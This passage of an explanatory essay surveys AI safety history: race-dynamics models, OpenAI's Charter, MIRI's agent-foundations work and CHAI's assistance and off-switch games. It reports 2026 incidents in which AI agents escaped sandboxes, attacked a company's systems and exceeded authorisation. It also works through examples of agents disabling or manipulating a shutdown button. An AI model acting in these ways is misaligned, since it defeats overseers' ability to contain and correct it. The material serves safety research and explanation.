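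Take µ = 1 and e = 1. Two teams will each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams will choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 per cent. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
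|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. The risk is also lower when teams know less about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but if skill matters a great deal (µ = 6), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take chances in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

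OpenAI's founders were adding one team, so their effect on the risk depends on how many teams were already racing. When µ and e are both 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, a single team has nobody to race and takes no risks, so a second team raises the risk from zero to 50 per cent. A third raises it to 67 per cent, and a sixth raises it from 80 to 83 per cent. The founders' reply is therefore strongest if the field was already crowded. Their emails often describe something closer to the opposite, with Google so far ahead that everyone else might become irrelevant. If Musk was right about that, OpenAI joined the race when a new team would add the most risk.

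All the teams in the model have the same values, but the founders would say they cared more about safety than winning. To represent them, we can add a third team that wants only to avoid a disaster and does not mind who succeeds. Its two rivals still have an enmity of 1. If the new team took every precaution, it would hardly ever win, and the less careful teams would. It does best by setting its safety 0.25 above theirs, and it wins about 14 per cent of the time. But the two rivals, facing more competition, reduce their own safety from 0.5 to about 0.43, and the overall risk rises from 50 per cent to between 53 and 54 per cent.

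This is far better than the 67 per cent that an ordinary third team would cause, but still worse than if the careful team had stayed out. For its entry to help, a team with good values would probably also need to be more capable than its rivals, or to persuade them to behave differently.

These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and his co-authors noted that real teams may dislike some rivals more than others, have only a vague idea of one another's progress, and change course during the race. Readers in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong thread about the paper, pointed out that the model has no regulator, and that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a system work at all. A company gains little by skipping the tests that stop its product from ignoring customers' instructions. The model also covers only one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release one system after another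 and can learn from failures that people survive.

### The Charter

OpenAI tried to deal with the danger of racing in the Charter it published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The draft that Altman had sent Musk on 2 April included an economic definition of AGI that covered only "creative work". The published version dropped the word "creative", so it also covers routine jobs, and a system that wrote excellent novels but could not do the accounts would be further from meeting it. OpenAI also undertook to count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build safe and beneficial AGI, so in principle it could succeed even if another organisation built AGI first.

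In the next clause, on benefits, OpenAI promised to use any influence it had over AGI for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It then declared, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as the trustee of a child's inheritance, must put someone else's interests before their own. If the trustee misspends the money, the child can go to court when she grows up. Humanity can't easily do that, and its members want incompatible things. The clause gives directors a reason to turn down a profitable but harmful deal, but it does not by itself let anyone else stop them from accepting it.

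The most unusual promise, listed under long-term safety, was that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI's leaders took this promise to mean that they would merge with such an organisation even if investors received little or nothing.

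The promise to assist a rival is the best answer to critics of the fourth claim. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, and such a promise should also reduce enmity. If OpenAI kept it, OpenAI would add a competitor early in the race but stop competing when the danger was greatest.

OpenAI itself decides whether to keep its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Suppose a careful rival has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within 18 months, and OpenAI's managers think their own chance is about the same. The promise applies only if the rival is ahead, so they can keep competing. They also judge whether the rival is safety-conscious enough, and they have a strong incentive to be strict. By the time the promise applies,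 the companies may have spent years neglecting safety to keep up with each other.

Another clause explains why OpenAI did not simply become a campaign group. The company thought policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough on their own, so it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". A further clause promised to cooperate with other institutions and share research that would help society, though OpenAI expected to publish less as the dangers grew. The company can act on the clause about capabilities every day, but it might need to keep its promise to help a rival only once.

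The promise is less secure than it was. In April 2026 Altman published five new principles for OpenAI that omitted the promise, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. That may go too far, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But the new commitment is much vaguer. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He did not say what would trigger this, or promise to stop competing. He promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain why the new ones omit the earlier promise.

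### Another careful company

In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which also builds very capable AI with the stated aim of making it safe. The argument for creating a rival to OpenAI was the same one that had justified founding OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. Musk later started his own AI company, xAI.

The argument has a weakness that is hard to see when only one group uses it. Each set of founders can compare the current field with the same field plus one careful company, and decide that the difference is small. But if three groups reason this way, the field gains three companies. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent, although the fifth team adds only five points.

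Some evidence indicates that this competition has made AI advance faster. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI, which produces text and images, might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. This can't be tested, and Google had the money and researchers to cause a boom by itself.

Anthropic may also have made OpenAI more careful. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Within days Altman set out his own position, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe enough, before its most important runs of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Altman hoped other companies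 would do the same. Escapes by OpenAI's own agents had given him a more urgent reason to speak than Amodei's essay.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents made an unauthorised attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Around that time, OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

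A month later, OpenAI had to stop again, pausing the training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During training in September, a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions in other cases, including by entering government websites without permission. It set teams of agents to find ways out of its restricted environments, and some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults they had found, cut off internet access for the models in training, and resumed on 1 October. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

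OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, but OpenAI was not satisfied with how well it stayed within what users had authorised. Persistence makes an assistant more useful, but it becomes a problem when the obstacle in its way was put there on purpose. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

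These events give the founders' argument some support. A leading company found a fault in its most advanced product and withheld the product from the public, even while competing fiercely for business customers. Its researchers also learned things about escaping agents that they could hardly have learned from weaker systems. But OpenAI had built those agents, and it paused only after they escaped. Nobody can know whether Google, without OpenAI to compete with, would have reached the same point later and with better safeguards.

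The pauses were also short. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considered even six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Amodei is right, a careful company that stopped for half a year would probably fall behind the other leading companies and lose the influence it had hoped to gain by being among them.

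Altman and Brockman drew a similar conclusion. In a post a few hours after Amodei announced the delay, they wrote that OpenAI's September pause had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become, which companies would relax as they grew more confident in its safety, and wanted common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. But according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, they suggested nobody to enforce the limits and did not mention governments. Companies would find voluntary limits much easier to abandon when a rival was three months behind. Amodei wanted regulators to have the power to block training, and Altman himself had welcomed federal safety rules in September and promised in his first email to Musk to "aggressively support all regulation".

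If OpenAI kept its promise to help a rival, Anthropic would be an obvious candidate. The day before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut, an interviewer asked Altman about Anthropic's safety practices. "I don't know," he replied, "and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* also quotes him calling "the race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and reports that he asked for more openness between companies. Armstrong's model partly supports him. The safest case in the model is one in which no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, but companies already know roughly how good their own systems are. If the enmity between two teams is moderate, letting each see the other's capability too reduces the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. More openness would also let OpenAI judge whether a rival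 was careful enough to deserve its help.

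## MIRI's mathematics of ideal agents

MIRI's researchers thought some of the most important safety work should be done before anyone built very capable systems, and that mathematicians could do it without a powerful AI to study. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, thought they had to help build such systems in order to make them safe. MIRI's researchers called their programme agent foundations, and in it they studied idealised agents, which are imaginary machines that reason and choose as well as possible.

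*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the programme's open problems. Nate Soares was running MIRI by 2016, and Benja Fallenstein was one of its mathematicians. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the agenda got its present title later, for a book due in 2017, to distinguish it from newer work on machine learning.

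### Solving a problem in principle

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. If Bird and Layzell had simulated the board instead, they would probably have left out radio waves and never learned that this could happen. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent machine to find far stranger plans. They thought its makers would need to explain why it would behave well, because good test results would not be enough.

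Such an explanation requires an exact description of the problem the machine must solve, and a reason to think this particular machine solves it. Nobody can give the reason before the machine exists, but people can work on the description now.

The favourite example of MIRI's researchers was chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play it, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. *Unbounded analysis* calls this kind of program an "unbounded solution", one that works only with an impossible amount of computing power. Shannon's program gave programmers an ideal to approximate, though it took them nearly half a century more to build one that could beat the world champion.

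MIRI later turned this into a test. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. What program would you write? We would know what to write, in principle, if the goal were instead to get high marks from an indestructible box that asks questions and scores the answers. The program would treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a theory of how the box works. It would discard the theories that the box's behaviour had refuted, give more weight to the simpler of those left, and choose the answers that the weighted theories predicted would score best.

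A machine built to make diamonds wouldn't receive a score for each one, so it would have to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and identify them again after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write that program. MIRI concluded that if we can't describe how an agent should reason even with unlimited computing power, we can't tell whether a practical machine approximates that reasoning well, and we should not trust a powerful one.

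Engineers rarely meet this standard. They built steam engines long before anyone had a good theory of heat, and improved them by trial and error. Many boilers exploded in the process, and MIRI's argument is roughly that developing AI the same way could also cause disasters.

### Reasoning, choosing and trusting

One gap in the theory of ideal agents is logical uncertainty, which means being unsure what follows from things you already know. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knew the position of every lever might still be unable to work out which chute the ball would reach.

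Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about what follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from those rules, as does 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be equally sure of both. Real reasoners can't be, and an AI that works out the consequences of its plans will face such uncertainty all the time.

Decision theory has a different gap. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the other gets nothing. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself and treats the copy's choice as fixed, defecting always earns more, so both defect and get £1. But the copy is bound to make the same choice, so each would have got £3 if the program had cooperated.

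It is hard to say what "if it cooperated" means for a program that was always going to defect. It gets harder if the other player runs the same method in a different programming language, or matches the first player's choice only 98 per cent of the time. If it matched 98 per cent of the time whichever choice the first player made, cooperating would earn £2.94 on average and defecting £1.08. A general theory would need a rule for when an agent may reason like this and when a resemblance is a coincidence. Soares and Fallenstein thought there had been some progress, because Mihály Bárász and his colleagues had designed programs that other programs can't exploit, and that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove certain things about each other.

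The third gap concerns how an AI could trust a more intelligent successor that it designs. The AI can't check everything the successor will do, because if it could work out all the successor's choices, the successor would not be more intelligent. It needs a general argument instead. For example, it could argue that the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe, and that these proofs are reliable because both AIs use the same logic.

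Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, blocks this argument. It applies to any formal system that can do basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If the system proves "if this system proves P, then P is true", then it also proves P. Let P be the statement that opening a certain valve is safe. The parent is trying to prove that if its successor proves P, then P is true, so that it can leave the details of the valve to the successor. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if its own system already proves that opening the valve is safe. If it could prove the same thing for every action, it could also prove every action safe, including fatal ones.

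The parent could avoid the difficulty by giving its successor a weaker logic. But each successor would have to do the same, so a machine that was supposed to keep improving would be able to prove less at each step. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that it might look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical agents would rely on probabilities, but replied that similar paradoxes had already appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

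### A market in mathematical beliefs

MIRI's best-known mathematical result deals with logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a 30 per cent probability must be willing to buy or sell the share for 30 cents.

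*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account of the definitions. On each day n, the reasoner publishes its prices, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. A trader is a rule for buying and selling in response to each day's prices. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

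We value a trader's cash and shares on a given day under every outcome for the unsettled statements that the proofs listed so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

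Suppose the price of a share in an unproven conjecture swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader can buy one share at 40, sell it at 60, and wait for the next fall. The trader never risks more than 40 cents and makes 20 cents on each cycle, so its profits have no limit. A logical inductor's prices can't behave like this, so they must eventually settle.

The criterion also makes the reasoner learn from patterns. Suppose it keeps pricing shares at 20 cents in statements that some distant digit of π is a 7. If there is no quick way to predict such digits, about a tenth of these statements will be true. A trader that sells the shares will make about 10 cents on each, or $100 on a thousand of them, and can limit its losses by keeping its bets small. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner must move its price close to 10 cents long before anyone has calculated the digits.

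Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. They had collected twelve properties that earlier writers wanted in a good reasoner, and designed their program around only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit. The other ten followed, including that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into paradoxes of self-reference. This is some progress on the problem of trust, although trusting a new machine with its own plans is harder than trusting yourself after more thought.

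The program would be useless in practice. It wastes computing power, has no way to select the questions worth working on, and guarantees very little about how long it will take to reach good beliefs. A market could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for its first million days and still satisfy the criterion if its prices were good afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They did something like what Shannon did for chess, but for logical uncertainty, and nobody has yet built a practical version.

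### The shutdown button

An agent may reason perfectly and still have the wrong goal, so people need to be able to correct it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and FHI's Stuart Armstrong introduced that term for an agent's disposition to accept correction. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

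Punishing an agent for deceiving people would not be enough, because it would still have a reason to look for tricks that its programmers' definition of deception had missed. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator, when a sensible engineer would redesign the heating element.

They also doubted that making the agent unsure of its goal would be enough. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. It might investigate which drugs make people feel best, and then resist anyone who tried to turn it off. CHAI's researchers later took a more hopeful view of uncertainty in their off-switch game.

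Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown problem because switching an agent off is the simplest kind of correction. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its ordinary goal until somebody presses the button, and then it and any agents it has built should shut down.

Suppose running normally is worth 100 to the agent and obeying a shutdown is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button would reduce the agent's payoff by 2. The agent can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1 if it leaves the button alone and 100 − 2 = 98 if it disables it, so it disables the button.

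A larger reward for shutting down can give the agent a reason to get the shutdown button pressed. If obeying a shutdown were worth 150 and the agent could cause a press by giving up 2, it would get 148 by doing so, compared with 105 if it left the press to chance. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something alarming so that a person would press it.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to balance the two. He imagined a person ready to blow up an AI with a detonator at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that wanted to survive would first try to seize the detonator or control the person. If the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do either, and the person could still destroy it. Armstrong's method was to correct the AI's utility function by subtracting the utility it would expect if the explosives went off and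 adding the utility it would expect if they did not.

For the button, the correction is

compensation = (expected value if nobody presses) − (expected value if somebody presses).

In the example this is 100 − 1 = 99. If the agent receives 99 whenever someone presses the button, leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (1 + 99) = 100. Disabling it is still worth 98, so the agent no longer has a motive to interfere with it.

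Unfortunately, the agent now has no motive to keep the button working either. Suppose a wire in it is corroding and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1. If the agent repairs it, running is worth 99, and the compensation falls so that shutting down is also worth 99. If it lets the wire fail, it expects 100. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to keep itself easy to shut down. For example, an agent writing software for construction machinery would not spend any time making the cranes stop when someone pressed the button.

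They also found a stranger fault. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10. The compensation for a press would make tails worth 10 as well, so the agent would build the arm. In a more serious case, it might arrange to be shut down after every disappointing result.

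Both faults arise because the agent behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong had warned in 2010 that indifference would need great care in an AI that improves itself. According to Soares and colleagues, an agent using a later version of his method does not neglect the button, but it still acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

Ordering the agent to preserve the button above all else would not help, because it might then use vast resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. "Shut down" is also hard to define. A machine that stops at once while a crane is lifting a load may kill somebody, but if it tidies up its building site first, it may keep running for days.

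The calculations apply only to agents that maximise expected utility, and Soares and colleagues did not expect the eventual solution to closely resemble theirs. Their main achievement was to show that it is very hard to state even a simple request, such as "let us turn you off", in a way that gives a clever agent no reason to get round it.

### The 2016 review

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute published little. It had published more by 2016, when Open Philanthropy arranged an unusually thorough review before deciding how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for five of MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further recruits might achieve. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

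Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers (including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano) shared the work of reviewing the papers. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter for safety.

Most reviewers thought the work was difficult but not impressive, except for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

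Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It explained that few people were qualified to judge the research, that its own view might be wrong, and that MIRI deserved credit for describing the problem of aligning AI in detail as early as 2001. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made progress. MIRI may well have been right, since its papers belonged to no established field. But the defence is awkward, because a donor who accepts it has no way to tell whether the work is good.

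MIRI had stronger grounds for complaint because the review covered its logical induction result, now the programme's best known, in the least detail. Its staff thought the result was better than their older work, but they had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation in person. The following year Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recorded a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years.

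### Critics and replies

Open Philanthropy also worried that only one member of MIRI's staff had much practical experience of machine learning. Readers of MIRI's posts had made similar objections. One, commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before building advanced machines, and had found even primitive prototypes immensely valuable for thinking about the question. Another, commenting on *MIRI's Approach*, thought MIRI was obsessed with exact solutions and suggested testing safety on a population of 100 childlike AGIs, then copying the safest designs as the population grew.

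MIRI answered that it never intended to run its ideal programs. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner either, but programmers use probability theory to see where their programs will fail. For example, if a program gives some possibility a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise that probability. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had worked out the theory of computation before there were modern computers, and MIRI hoped to do something similar for reasoning machines. MIRI agreed that testing was essential but did not think it would be enough.

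This last point is right, and childlike AGIs might be safe only because they were childlike. The comparison with Turing is weaker. We remember him because his theory turned out to describe the machines people built. MIRI could not know that its theory would do the same, and so far it has not. Developers train language models on examples, and nobody has shown that these models resemble a logical inductor or a maximiser of expected utility closely enough for the theorems to apply. The advisers' doubt about deep learning now looks like the most important finding of the review.

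MIRI responded to the growth of machine learning by announcing a second research agenda, on aligning advanced learning systems, in *New paper* (2016). It planned to spend about half of its researchers' time on this work.

### After the review

In 2017 MIRI changed direction again, making what it later called an "engineering-heavy" set of research directions its main focus. From 2018 it kept most of the results private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on this work. MIRI (2020) also quoted Soares's view that the work had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirmed that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for new approaches.

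A smaller group at MIRI had continued to study agent foundations, and Soares was not judging that work. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published *Cartesian Frames*, about ways of dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that have no hypothesis complex enough to describe the world exactly.

MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2024, and Garrabrant and the rest of that group left at the end of June, intending to continue as independent researchers. In August, Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had not yet found other funding. Late in the year, a member of MIRI's communications staff told Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research but much less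 than before.

Philosophers have also taken up the shutdown problem. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed giving an AI the final goal of shutting itself down. An AI that escaped human control and reached its own shutdown button would then press it and do no further harm. This would be the sort of tripwire Jaan Tallinn hoped for in 2011.

Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such an AI might manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious. An AI that can reach the button has no need to threaten anyone, but it also has no reason to do any work before pressing it. To get useful work from the AI, its designers would have to keep the button out of its reach until it had finished, and in the meantime it might find that frightening them into pressing the button was quicker than doing the work.

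## CHAI and machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell founded CHAI to study machines that try to do what people want but start out unsure what that is. This uncertainty gives them a reason to accept correction. Russell thought it was a mistake to give a machine a definite goal, whereas MIRI's researchers gave their hypothetical agents one and looked for a way to make those agents let people switch them off.

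Berkeley launched the centre on 29 August 2016, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell's partners at Berkeley were Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who worked on robots, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Four computer scientists from other universities also joined: Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

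CHAI's first grant was $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy (2016), more than twice as much per year as it gave MIRI at about the same time. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, which was also paying for CFI. But he had plans for most of that money and did not intend to announce a centre without a lot more. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused than Russell on the dangers of advanced AI. It estimated a 50 per cent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. In January 2021 it renewed the grant with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center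 for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

### The standard model

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Russell called the usual way of designing AI the "standard model". A designer writes down an objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell had taught this approach to a generation of students through his textbook, which also contains an example of how it fails. If a robot vacuum cleaner gets a reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever.

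The vacuum cleaner's owner would soon notice the problem and fix it. A more capable machine with a faulty objective would have a reason to prevent the repair, just as Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay on. Under the standard model, greater intelligence makes the problem worse because the machine gets better at achieving the wrong objective. When CHAI opened, Russell said that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster", according to Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn*.

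He proposed three principles instead. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. He used "preferences" to mean everything people might care about, including other people's welfare. He intended the principles to guide designers, so a machine would not have to interpret them as it would Asimov's laws.

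The first principle means that the machine values its own survival only as a way of being useful. The second gives it something to learn. The third makes it pay attention to people, since a machine that was unsure of its goal but saw no connection between that goal and human behaviour would have no reason to stop when told to. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001 for a machine that would treat its programmers' corrections as help, and Russell's group tried to show mathematically when a machine would do so.

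### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set S of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ;
- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
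- a set Θ of possible values of θ, which describes what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players share;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and earn the same reward, and the world then moves to its next state. If the game is about housework, θ might be how much the human values a tidy kitchen compared with a quiet evening. The robot knows how θ enters the reward formula, but has to work out the value of θ from what the human does.

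Russell had helped to develop an earlier method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out which rewards would make those actions the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave two reasons why this is not enough. First, if a robot sees that a woman wants coffee every morning and adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of getting her what she wants. Second, the method assumes she acts as if nobody were watching. But someone teaching a robot to make coffee will explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, even though this takes longer than just making the coffee.

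Their example of teaching involves office supplies. A woman makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her immediate gain, she makes two staples. The robot infers that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 46.92. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 at first, but the robot infers that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She does better by slightly misleading the robot about which she prefers, because this teaches it how little she minds. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, since at the lower limit 92 staples are also worth 51.

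They also tested this on a simulated robot that had to navigate a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. An expert who went straight to the best square and stayed there taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. The robot did better after a demonstration designed to teach it, which also visited other good squares.

A machine can also learn too little because several goals explain the same action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls the resulting limit an "inference ceiling". Suppose a robot thinks a guest is equally likely to want tea or to be just as happy with coffee. She fills the kettle. A guest who wants tea always does this, while an indifferent guest does it half the time, so the robot should be only two-thirds sure that she wants tea. But if indifferent guests knew the robot was watching and always went to the coffee machine to show their indifference,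 filling the kettle would prove that she wanted tea. An assistance game allows for this kind of cooperation, which inverse reinforcement learning leaves out.

### The off-switch game

The same group used the model to study the shutdown problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If the robot acts at once, it bypasses her, for instance by disabling the switch.

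A robot clearing out a flat might find a box of old letters. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner would be glad to lose them, worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that she would be heartbroken, worth −10. Throwing them away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks, and the owner never makes mistakes, she will let it continue when the value is +10 and switch it off otherwise. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

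Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, whatever it believes about the action. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it gains by deferring, because her decision gives it information. If only lightning could trip the switch, waiting would give the robot some chance of getting its average of 2, so waiting would never beat acting. MIRI's researchers had given their agent no reason to treat the button as evidence about its goal, and at best they had made it indifferent to the button.

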